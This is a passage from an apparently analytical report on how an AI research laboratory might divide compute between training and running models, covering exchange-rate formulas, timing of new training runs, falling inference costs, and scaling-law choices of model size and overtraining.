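The formula also implies that doubling both training and inference compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), or four if c is 1. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that uses 10²⁶ FLOP for each. Doubling its inference compute doubles its output. Training with twice as much compute and leaving inference at 10²⁶ FLOP also doubles output. Doing both quadruples output for twice the total compute.

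In this example, neither amount is ever more than twice the other. Epoch AI shows more generally that for returns of this kind, the trade only has to hold while the ratio of training to inference stays within fixed limits. These returns can't continue forever, because producing an original token must take at least about one FLOP, which limits output per FLOP, and because beyond some amount of training a model stops getting usefully better at a given task.

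### Using estimates of research pace

The estimates of c from single tasks leave out duplicated work and coordination between copies. The copies exponent p and the quality exponent q include them, so they give a second way of finding the best split. By definition:

pace ∝ T^q × copies^p

Under the square-root rule, the number of copies is proportional to I ÷ √T. Substituting this gives:

pace ∝ T^(q − p/2) × I^p = (I × T^c)^p, with c = (q − p/2) ÷ p

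Subtracting p/2 is correct only if q describes the gain from better training with the number of copies held fixed. Forethought's value of 2 for q/p meets this condition because it already adds back the extra compute needed to run a larger model. So c is 1.5 and the training share is 60%. If the value had instead been for a fixed inference budget, c would have been 2 and the share 67%.

The 2.2-fold gain based on the AI 2027 survey also assumes a fixed number of copies. It uses only the improvement in rank that Greenblatt guessed, and Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* sets out his guess in full. The table also includes the 3.5-fold gain that would result if the developer could turn the extra copies and speed in that guess into quality.

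| Basis of the estimate | p | Pace with ten times the effective training compute | c | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's chosen value | 0.3 | 4 times | 1.5 | 60% |
| Survey | 0.3 | 2.2 times | 0.64 | 39% |
| Survey, with copies and speed turned into quality | 0.3 | 3.5 times | 1.3 | 57% |
| Survey | 0.15 | 2.2 times | 1.8 | 64% |
| Survey | 0.6 | 2.2 times | 0.07 | 7% |

The last two rows show how much the survey estimate depends on p. At p = 0.6, extra copies are so useful that a larger model barely makes up for the copies it displaces. If q were below p/2, a larger model wouldn't make up for them, and the laboratory should train the smallest model that can do the work. Forethought's 60% doesn't change with p, because Forethought estimated the ratio q/p directly.

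Greenblatt overall prefers a different way to convert skill into compute, though he thinks rank may work better near the level of top humans. He guesses that ten times the effective compute raises an AI's skill by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, and he puts the best few researchers at an AI company about three standard deviations above the median employee. The survey's 6.25-fold gain in pace then takes 2.5 factors of ten in compute, so each factor of ten makes research 2.1 times as fast. At p = 0.3 the training share is 36%, close to the 39% from ranks.

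The guess of 1.2 is very uncertain. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. But AlphaGo Zero's progress during training suggests two to four standard deviations for each factor of ten. Using the AlphaGo Zero values would raise the training share to between 56% and 75%. These figures also concern effective compute, and Greenblatt is mainly thinking of gains from better algorithms, so a laboratory that gets its extra training compute by using more chips may see a different improvement.

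For the laboratory, the difference between spending 39% and 60% of the budget on training is smaller than it sounds. At 60%, it trains a model with about 235 billion parameters and can run 9,400 copies for a year. At 39%, the model has about 189 billion parameters and the laboratory can run 17,700 copies. Both splits are far from the original plans. If Forethought's estimate is right, the best split makes research about 1.3 times as fast as the training-heavy plan and 1.8 times as fast as the running-heavy one. If the survey estimate is right, those figures are 1.5 and 1.2.

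Increasing returns look weaker when measured by the pace of research. With c = 1.5, increasing the budget tenfold multiplies I × T^c by 316, but research becomes only 5.6 times as fast at p = 0.3, or 3.1 times as fast with the survey estimate. If compute for experiments also grows tenfold, both figures double under Forethought's equation.

The same budget may also have to cover experiments, as it does in much AI research. In that equation, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, multiplying experiments by n multiplies the pace by n^0.3. The best share for each use is proportional to its exponent: 0.45 for training, 0.3 for running copies and 0.3 for experiments. The laboratory would spend about 43% on training and just under 29% on each of the others. With the survey estimate, training would get 24% and the others 38% each. The ratio of training to running copies stays the same as before, because in this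 equation a given percentage increase in one input always has the same effect, whatever the amounts of the others. Forethought calls this an important assumption.

### How much a wrong split costs

The laboratory won't know c exactly, so it matters how much output it loses by choosing the wrong share. The table shows output as a percentage of the best possible at each value of c.

| Share spent on training | c = 0.65 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 |
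|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| 25% | 92% | 75% | 50% |
| 40% | 100% | 96% | 82% |
| 50% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| 60% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| 75% | 63% | 75% | 87% |
| 90% | 28% | 36% | 46% |
| 95% | 15% | 19% | 25% |

If the laboratory spends 60% of its budget on training because it believes c is 1.5, and c is really 0.65, it loses about 13% of its output. If it spends 95% on training, it loses about 85% of its output. An even split loses no more than 5% for c between 0.65 and 1.5, about 8% if c is 0.5, and about 16% if c is 2.

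If we measure output as the pace of research, with p = 0.3, the 13% loss shrinks further to a 4% slowdown, and the 85% loss to a 44% slowdown.

Once a laboratory has good reason to think c is between about 0.65 and 1.5, it gains little from measuring c more precisely. It would learn more by checking whether the model it plans to train can do the work at all, because the formula assumes it can.

### When returns to inference aren't linear

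Assuming linear returns to inference is reasonable for separate tasks, such as thousands of routine analyses. The assumption also doesn't change the best split if diminishing returns apply to I × T^c as a whole. It can give the wrong split when extra inference becomes less useful but extra training doesn't.

In the *AIRA_2* formula, the returns to agents and to hours are each logarithmic, so at large numbers each tenfold increase in either adds about the same amount instead of multiplying the result by a constant. This means the copies exponent, p, falls as the group grows. Under the survey estimate, a fall in p from 0.3 to 0.15 would raise the training share from 39% to 64%. A laboratory with a large budget may therefore need to spend a larger share on training than one with a small budget.

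*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) reaches a similar result with a simplified mathematical model in which a fixed budget is split between training examples and repeated attempts at inference. Training also makes the chance of failure fall faster as attempts are added. While this effect lasts, a calculation that ignores it underestimates the value of training.

Once the effect levels off, the benefit of further training falls as the square of the compute already used for it. The benefit of further attempts falls as a higher power, β + 2, where β describes how quickly failures decline with more attempts. The best split makes these two benefits equal, so the best amount of inference compute is proportional to training compute raised to the power 2 ÷ (β + 2). If β is 1, a developer that increases training compute 1,000-fold should increase inference compute only 100-fold, so the training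 share rises with the budget. The model minimises a weighted sum of two kinds of error, and somebody has to choose the weight, so it is a better guide to the direction of the change than to the right share for a laboratory.

Spending more on inference can be better when further training would help little. In the simplified model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, generating more candidate answers beats adding training data in some cases, including when the data are already ample and the scoring is accurate. A laboratory in that position should spend a smaller share of its compute on training.

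### When the trade has limits

The formula also assumes that training and inference can replace each other without limit, which they can't. This matters less for moderate changes. Moving the training share from 25% to 75% triples training compute and cuts inference compute to a third, a change of about half an order of magnitude in each. Most of the techniques that Villalobos and Atkinson studied allow trades of at least that size.

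A larger problem arises if a task needs a minimum level of ability. Suppose only a model trained with at least 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP can succeed at it. The laboratory then has to spend at least 73% of its budget on training, even if c would be 0.65 for models above that level, leaving at most 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for running the model. If the minimum is above the whole budget, no split works.

More training can also stop improving results on the task. If that happens at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the laboratory should stop training there, which uses 27% of its budget, and use the rest to run copies of the model. With a budget ten times as large, the same training run would use less than 3%.

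Between these limits, c usually changes with the split, so one calculation may not be enough. Suppose c is 1.5 near an even split, for which the formula gives a training share of 60%. If c is only 1.2 near 60%, the formula gives 55%. Repeating the calculation leads to about 57%, where the formula's result matches the planned share. Output changes so little in this range that the laboratory could just as well stop after the first round.

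### How AI companies divide their compute

Large AI companies face a similar decision. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024.

Spending figures show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's total cloud spending at $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion in those years. By these figures, R&D took about 74% of cloud spending in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, also mostly on research and training.

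The value of c implied by OpenAI's accounts can differ tenfold depending on what counts as training. If all R&D counts, the 55% share implies that OpenAI acts as if c were about 1.2. But R&D includes much more than final training runs, which Denain and Wu found took 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at three companies. If that range holds for OpenAI in 2025, final runs made up only 11% to 22% of what it spent on final runs and inference together, and the implied c would be between 0.12 and 0.28.

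The inference figures are uncertain too. They probably leave out the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which could be as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including that much would turn an even split into 60% for inference. Anthropic's figures probably do include such compute, because Anthropic pays for it. Companies rarely disclose which chips they use, and Epoch AI says in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that its estimates of total capacity involve some guesswork.

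Even perfect figures would be weak evidence about research, because customers largely determine how much inference these companies run. If OpenAI's users, who number around a billion, doubled their use and R&D stayed the same, inference would rise from half of the company's compute to two thirds, although the trade-off between training and inference would not have changed. Customers also pay for that inference, which helps fund later training. A laboratory running its own AI researchers has no such income, and it can choose how many copies to run. Compute that an AI company uses to run research agents internally presumably counts as R&D, so the company's inference share may leave out the kind of work the laboratory is planning.

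Deadlines and competition also affect spending on training. GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's R&D spending was growing. Epoch AI attributes this to new methods of training models to reason, which gave better results for the money than more pre-training did. Applying those methods to a larger model would have needed more time, data and compute for experiments than OpenAI could spare while rivals were ahead of it in coding. A laboratory without competitors might have trained its model for longer.

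## Deciding when to train a new model

The formula for splitting a budget doesn't account for the order of events within the year. Order matters to a laboratory that already has a usable model, because the same chips can't train a new model and run the old one for research at the same time. Whether a new model is worth training therefore depends largely on how much time would be left to use it.

### The break-even calculation

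Suppose the deadline is 12 months away and the current model produces one unit of research a month when it runs on all the laboratory's chips. If the laboratory keeps running it until the deadline, the total is 12 units. The laboratory could instead train a new model on half the chips for four months while the current model runs on the other half, then run the new model on all of them. The current model would produce 2 units during training. If the new model produces r times as much research per unit of compute, it would produce 8r units in the remaining eight months. The total, 2 + 8r, is more than 12 only if r is above 1.25. With a six-month deadline, the new model would run for only two months, and 2 + 2r is more than 6 only if r is above 2.

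The general rule is:

break-even r = 1 + (training compute ÷ compute left after training)

In months of the whole set of chips, training takes 2 here, and 8 or 2 are left afterwards.

| Months to the deadline | Half the chips train for 4 months | All the chips train for 2 months | Half the chips for 4 months, one run in five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 1.29 | 1.5 |
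| 12 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.31 |
| 24 | 1.1 | 1.09 | 1.13 |

Training on all the chips uses the same compute but finishes two months earlier, so the new model doesn't have to be as good to be worth training. However, research stops completely during the two-month run, and spreading the run over twice as many chips may use them less efficiently. The last column assumes that a failed run produces nothing and that the laboratory then goes back to its old model.

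These thresholds apply to separate tasks, where output grows in proportion to compute. On a single project with p = 0.3, halving the number of copies slows research by only 19%, but a better model also speeds it up less. To be worth training, the new model needs to be about 1.35 times as productive per unit of compute with a 12-month deadline, and 2.9 times with a six-month one.

The exchange rate c determines how much training compute the new model needs to pass the threshold. Output per unit of inference compute is proportional to training compute raised to the power c, so at c = 1 the new model needs 1.25 times the old model's training compute for the 12-month deadline and twice as much for the six-month deadline. At c = 0.65, it needs 1.4 and 2.9 times as much. In the running example, training on half the chips for four months provides about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a model with 124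 billion parameters. If the existing model used more training compute than that, the new one can be better only through better methods.

Better training methods alone may justify training a new model. If they make training three times as efficient each year and the old model is a year old, a new run of the same size has three times the effective training compute. If the laboratory knows the new methods, this roughly doubles output per unit of compute at c = 0.65 and triples it at c = 1.

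### How falling costs raise the threshold

A laboratory can also get a better model by waiting for someone else to release one. If a free model as good as the one it would train appears in month 8, the laboratory's model has an advantage only until then. The threshold is therefore 1.5, the value for an eight-month deadline, even though the project lasts a year.

Suppose the best freely available model steadily triples its output per unit of compute over a year, and the laboratory can switch to it at any time. A model trained in the first four months must then be about 2.3 times as productive as today's to be worth training, instead of 1.25 times. This improvement makes it harder to justify training a general-purpose model, but matters less for a model with skills that nobody else is likely to provide.

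Researchers disagree about how quickly costs fall. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer outputs, so users pay an added inference cost every time they use a new ability. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this cost is high at first but doesn't last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two years.

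Several changes contribute to the fall. Smaller models catch up with older large ones, partly through distillation; models need fewer tokens; and chips and the software that runs models improve. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell almost ninefold in eight months, but the newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

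Epoch AI also warns that a model below some size may be unable to do long, varied tasks, however its developer trains it. It adds that distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which may exaggerate the fall in costs. A research laboratory should probably expect its own costs to fall more slowly than benchmark costs.

### Token prices and task prices

Most measures of AI prices have fallen, though at very different rates, and one has risen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale based on benchmark scores.

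| Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Price per token of models already on sale (Zhu) | Down 7% |
| Price per token at equal capability, across the models on sale (Zhu) | Down about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%) |
| Price of reaching a given benchmark score with the most cost-effective models (Gundlach and colleagues) | Down 5 to 10 times |
| Cost of reaching a given performance by the cheapest route (Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, cited by Zhu) | Down about 13 times |
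| Price of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark (Gundlach and colleagues) | Up 3 to 18 times |

Most of these figures are compatible. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model, but new models arrive at similar prices and can do more, so capability per dollar rises in steps. Zhu's average covers the whole market, while the larger estimates cover only the best deals and count both the price per token and the number of tokens needed to finish a task. Meanwhile, the best-scoring model at any time tends to be large and to generate long chains of reasoning, so running it keeps getting more expensive.

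The periods also differ. Zhu finds no fall between January and July 2026. Zhu has withdrawn a result on the price per completed task from an earlier version of the paper because the data can't distinguish a rise from a fall. That result applied a single measurement of tokens per task, taken in the summer of 2026, to every earlier month, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind the thirteenfold estimate. Zhu's work therefore neither supports nor refutes the large falls in task prices.

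The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues also have wide margins of error. On graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. For software repairs, the interval includes the possibility that the price did not fall. The fall was also uneven: 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A laboratory therefore gains much more from waiting if it needs an ability only the best models have than if it runs routine analyses on an ordinary model.

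A laboratory with its own chips should use a lower rate than a buyer, because cheaper hardware and narrower profit margins don't make its existing chips do more work. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of better methods alone by looking at models with freely downloadable parameters, where competition keeps prices close to costs, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. They found an improvement of about threefold a year, the rate used in the waiting example above.

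A buyer who postpones work to wait for lower prices is partly betting that sellers will keep accepting thin margins. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that competition has pushed AI companies to price aggressively and that, according to the research firm PitchBook, their margins are still negative. Anthropic is an exception, with a margin that rose from −94% in 2024 to about +40% in 2025.

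### Why very long training runs lose

Progress in training methods also limits how long a training run should last. Suppose a laboratory wants the best possible model in 24 months, has a fixed number of chips, and expects methods to become three times as efficient each year. If it starts now and keeps today's methods throughout, it gets 24 months' worth of training. If it waits a year, it has only 12 months left, but each is worth three months with today's methods, for a total of 36. If it waits 18 months, the total drops to 31.

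Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* calculates how long a training run should last. If training gets more efficient at a continuous rate g per year, a short delay in starting makes the rest of the run more efficient by a fraction equal to g times the delay, but shortens the run by the length of the delay. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/g years. With improvements in hardware alone, the best length is about 3.55 years. If budgets also grow, it falls to about nine months, because a team that waits can afford more chips.

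A later Epoch AI update combines threefold yearly progress in methods with a 1.35-fold yearly gain in hardware performance per dollar. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 and a best training run length of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The update leaves out budget growth because a developer can add new chips during a run. The longest runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. At that rate, they would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

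If a laboratory's stock of chips is fixed, only improvements in training methods count toward the limit on how long a run should last. If methods improve threefold a year, the longest sensible run is 10.9 months. This is almost exactly the 332 days of the training-heavy plan, so that run is at the limit rather than clearly beyond it. But the limit is very sensitive to the rate of improvement. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That interval puts the longest sensible run at anywhere from 3 to 32 months.

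*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. They are less comparable than they look, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. Tadepalli finds in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

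The calculation also assumes that chips sit idle before the run starts and that the model is needed only on the final day. A laboratory with a usable model can do research while it waits, and it needs time to use the new model, so its best run is shorter than the limit. A laboratory that can adopt new methods partway through a run has less reason to delay starting.

If the deadline is 12 months away, the exact start date of a training run may not matter much. For example, assume that a two-month run on all the chips would double output per unit of compute if it began today, and that each improvement in methods raises the new model's output by the same factor. Total output by the deadline is then 20 units if the run starts now, 21.4 if it starts after three months, and 19.9 if it starts after six, compared with 12 if no new model is trained.

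### Many mediocre researchers or a few expensive experts

When to train a new model also depends on what the first AI systems that can do a whole research project will be like. A laboratory should prepare to coordinate them if they are numerous and mediocre, but it will have to ration them if they are excellent and need a great deal of compute to run.

Lukas Finnveden argued for the first possibility in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). The chips that trained a model on D tokens can generate about 3D tokens in the time the training took. Larger models train on more text, so the chips from a larger run can generate more tokens per second afterwards. Finnveden estimated that if a run used a quarter of the world's AI chips for a year, those chips could then generate at least 20 million tokens per second. The compute rules used here give about 30 million.

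No research field has anything like that many people thinking at once. With 100,000 human AI researchers, there would be 200 tokens for every second each of them worked. AI could therefore match the field's output even if an average token were worth far less than a second of a researcher's thought, by using long chains of reasoning, finely divided tasks and huge numbers of attempts. Finnveden concludes that AI will change the world through mediocre or specialised thinking before it is broadly better than human experts.

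Finnveden acknowledges that the argument assumes numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. Trammell's limit on dividing up research is one reason to doubt this. Tadepalli adds that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, copies can't do tasks beyond their ability, so unlimited copies raise research capacity at most about sixfold if AI can do half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%.

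Greenblatt's reply doesn't depend on that objection. If developers reach expert-level performance by using a great deal of inference on each task, each expert-level worker takes so much compute that the first ones will be few. He illustrates this with a rough calculation:

1. A leading company has $15 million worth of compute per hour, three years after a year in which OpenAI spent about $5 billion and with spending tripling annually.
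2. A top human expert costs $300 an hour, so the same money would pay for 50,000 of them.
3. The first equally good AI costs ten times as much per hour of work, which leaves 5,000.
4. AI works about four times as many hours as a person, so these do the work of 20,000 people.

That is a tiny fraction of the several hundred million copies that Karnofsky expected. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud services in 2025, close to the $15 billion that Greenblatt's growth rate implies for the first year. The tenfold cost in step 3 is a guess, and doubling it would halve the result.

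Greenblatt doesn't expect the shortage to last. He finds it plausible that it will end in three months or less. If efficiency improved 50-fold a year, 20,000 workers would become a million within a year. At Epoch AI's figure of 5 to 10 times a year, the same increase would take 20 to 29 months. His shorter estimates therefore require much faster progress than in the past, presumably because AI is doing the research.

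Evidence since 2025 supports Greenblatt on the hardest tasks. The price of running the best model on a benchmark has risen, and this is good evidence because the tasks stay the same. Greenblatt has pointed out that costs can otherwise rise simply because models take on larger tasks. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher inference spending. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems also look like scarce, expensive expertise, at about $44,000 per solved problem including failures.

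For everyday research work, the evidence fits Finnveden's view better. OpenAI's agents already put in more workdays than its staff but do little of the high-level planning. Weaker models are also cheap enough to run in large numbers. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, puts the cost of a basic run at $8.46 per task with Astra and $0.055 with a GLM model at October 2026 list prices, a ratio of about 150 to 1.

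Another finding weakens the assumption that more inference reliably produces better work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that when agents used more tokens on coding tasks, they weren't more likely to succeed. Agents use more tokens when a problem is hard or they are stuck, so this doesn't show that a larger budget is useless. But it suggests that expert-level work may require a better model, in which case the first expert-level AIs could be cheaper to run than Greenblatt supposes.

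The two predictions are about different times, so both could come true. Mediocre systems could do most of the routine work for years before the first AI matches top experts, and that AI could still need a lot of compute to run at first. A laboratory with a one-year deadline would then be able to run many copies of a mediocre system throughout the project, but only a few copies of an expert-level one, perhaps only near the end.

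## Choosing the model's size and length of training

A laboratory training a new model has to choose how many parameters to give it (N) and how many tokens of text to train it on (D). Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of training compute, a model half the size can be trained on twice as much text. The smaller model needs half as much compute to generate each token, but it may be less capable.

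*Agentic Large Language Models* describes models with well under 20 training tokens per parameter as undertrained and models with far more as overtrained. GPT-3 and Gopher had one or two tokens per parameter, while Meta's Llama 3 8B had almost 1,900. In Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for MIRI, models shrank by about 42% a year relative to the size that would be best for training alone.

### The loss formula

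A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues described how it depends on size and data with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to its limited training. Only the last two can be reduced, so their sum is called the reducible loss.

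For a fixed training budget, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in model size would lower it as much as a 1% increase in data. The best size grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power β ÷ (α + β). If α and β are equal, that power is one half, which gives the square-root rule.

The values that Hoffmann and colleagues published for this formula contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that they implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published values worse. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a figure and fitted the formula again:

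L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This version is consistent with the ratio of about 20. Its exponent for the best size is 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data and found a similar exponent of about 0.50, with an interval 0.045 wide.

Uncertainty in the exponent matters more when the budget is far larger than those used to estimate it. The largest budget in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' main experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 40,000 times that budget, an error of 0.025 in the exponent changes the best model size by about 30%.

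### One trillion parameters or 250 billion

Suppose a developer has 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training, about eleven times the laboratory's whole budget. It could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which is close to the best combination, or one with 250 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives their reducible losses:

- 1 trillion parameters: 0.03232 (size) + 0.02842 (data) = 0.06074
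- 250 billion parameters: 0.05234 (size) + 0.01712 (data) = 0.06946

The smaller model's reducible loss is 14% higher, but it uses a quarter as much compute per token. The lowest possible reducible loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.178, so a model of the best size would match the smaller model's loss if trained with 47% of the compute.

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. All four models use the same training compute.

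| Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Equivalent share of the training compute | Training compute needed to match the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.0607 | 100% | 1 times |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 0.0632 | 80% | 1.4 times |
| 250 billion | 80 trillion | 0.0695 | 47% | 7 times |
| 125 billion | 160 trillion | 0.0799 | 21% | No amount is enough |

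Overtraining is therefore only slightly inefficient when moderate but very inefficient when extreme. The 30% uncertainty about the best size also matters little, since even halving the size raises the reducible loss by only 4%.

Whether overtraining speeds up research depends on how useful the extra copies are. The same inference compute can run twice as many copies of the half-size model. With Forethought's estimates of q = 0.6 and p = 0.3, research would go 0.80^0.6 × 2^0.3 ≈ 1.08 times as fast as with the trillion-parameter model. With the quarter-size model, it would be about 3% slower than with the trillion-parameter model. With the lower value of q from the AI 2027 survey, research would be 14% faster with the half-size model and 17% faster with the quarter-size one. These figures assume that models with equal loss are equally good at research.

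The result also depends on which version of the formula the developer uses. With Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded values, the 250-billion-parameter model has about 1% lower loss than the trillion-parameter one, so it would be better and would take less compute to run.

The formula also assumes that the developer has enough new text. If the developer has only 20 trillion tokens, the 250-billion-parameter model must be trained on each token four times. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that the formula doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text and can't represent overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. Their replacement formula includes an overfitting term that grows with the model's size and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) predicts that for a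 given collection of text, there is a compute budget beyond which more repetition does harm. A developer short of text may therefore be unable to overtrain as much as the table suggests.

### Counting the compute for running the model

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, include the cost of running the model in the choice of size. They fix the loss the model must reach and the number of tokens it will process over its lifetime, D_inf, and then look for the values of N and D that minimise:

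6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf

If the model will process few tokens in use compared with its training text, the best model size and length of training are close to the usual ones. As use grows, a smaller model becomes worth the extra training it needs to match a larger one. For example, a developer might want the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expect it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 17% of the total compute.

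Suppose the developer with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training plans to spend as much again on running its trillion-parameter model, enough to process 60 trillion tokens. The corrected formula implies that it could reach the same loss and process the same number of tokens with 11% less total compute. It would do this by training a model with about 650 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens, or 54 tokens per parameter. So when compute is split roughly evenly between training and inference, some overtraining is worthwhile, but much less than many developers do.

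Hardware efficiency can justify training an even smaller model for longer. According to Sardana and colleagues, chips typically achieve 40% to 60% of their maximum speed in training but sometimes only about 1% when generating text. For a model with the quality of Chinchilla that processes 2 trillion tokens during inference, the usual size uses only 1.3% more FLOP than the size that minimizes FLOP, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest size. A laboratory that processes many requests together would use its chips more efficiently, so its best choice would be closer to the one based on FLOP.

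Sardana and colleagues also tested whether very long training keeps improving a model. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling in every case, although they trained only the smallest model on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

But long training helped less than predicted by formulas fitted to ordinary runs. Almost all of Hoffmann and colleagues' data came from runs with at most about 100 tokens per parameter. The quarter-size model in the table has 320, so its real disadvantage is probably larger than 14%. Ruiloba Portilla describes the long-training experiments as shrinking models to 10,000 tokens per parameter "without an impact on loss", but they show only that a model of a given size kept improving with more text.

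### Choosing size, data and attempts together

Sardana and colleagues assume that the model answers each request once. If it makes many attempts and a checker picks a correct one, a smaller model has another advantage, because it can make more attempts with the same compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, published in April 2026, Roberts, Cho and colleagues choose parameters, training tokens and the number of attempts (k) together. Their "Train-to-Test" laws look for the best performance within two separate limits:

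- training: 6 × N × D ≤ training budget
- inference: 2 × N × k ≤ inference budget per token

The laws therefore don't determine how to divide compute between training and inference. Once the laboratory has chosen a split, the model's size, N, determines the number of attempts, k, which equals the inference budget divided by 2N.

Roberts and colleagues model performance in two ways. The first adds a term for attempts to the loss formula:

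L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of −log(pass@k) over problems, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A larger model reduces the second term but increases the last one, because it leaves compute for fewer attempts.

The second approach predicts pass@k directly. It uses the original loss formula to estimate the model's average success rate on one attempt and how much the success rate varies between problems. It models this variation with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and then averages pass@k over the distribution. For example, if the average success rate is 4% and the distribution's parameters are 0.2 and 4.8, the model solves about 21% of problems within ten attempts, compared with 34% if all problems were equally hard.

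Roberts and colleagues fitted both approaches to 106 saved models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They tested the models on eight tasks, including predicting the last word of a passage, answering school science questions and doing simple arithmetic. Under both approaches, the recommended model was far smaller and the recommended amount of training text far larger than under the usual rule, and these differences were greater with the second approach.

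To check these predictions, they fitted the laws to 85 existing models and compared the results with new, heavily overtrained ones. (They report training 21 new models, but in one place refer to 16.) The first approach had an average error of 2.8% and the second 8.4%, and both predicted somewhat better performance than the models achieved. At equal training and inference budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best conventional one on all eight tasks:

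| Task | Best overtrained model | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Elementary science questions | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

With this inference budget, the 37-million-parameter model could make 27 attempts, while the larger models could make only one or two. The 6ND rule implies that the smaller model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter.

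Overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three of the science question sets, and the best overtrained model scored higher each time. But the gap sometimes narrowed. On one set, the overtrained model scored more than five times as high as the conventional one before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning with one of the two methods, the scores were 66.8% and 57.6%. The recommended amount of overtraining also fell slightly, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

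These results are weak evidence about a research model. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the forecasts extend to training budgets about 400,000 times larger than the largest one tested. The tasks had short answers, and the scores assume a perfect checker that uses no compute. If the 455-million-parameter model checked each attempt, using its usual compute per token, the 37-million-parameter model could make only two attempts instead of 27. The inference limit also leaves out attention and memory, so it treats a token late in a long answer as needing no more compute or memory than the first.

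### Long texts make small models less economical

When answers are long, reading stored information about earlier tokens can take more chip time than anything else, because the total amount read grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. Chips that process many requests together can load the parameters once for all of them, but each request needs its own stored information.

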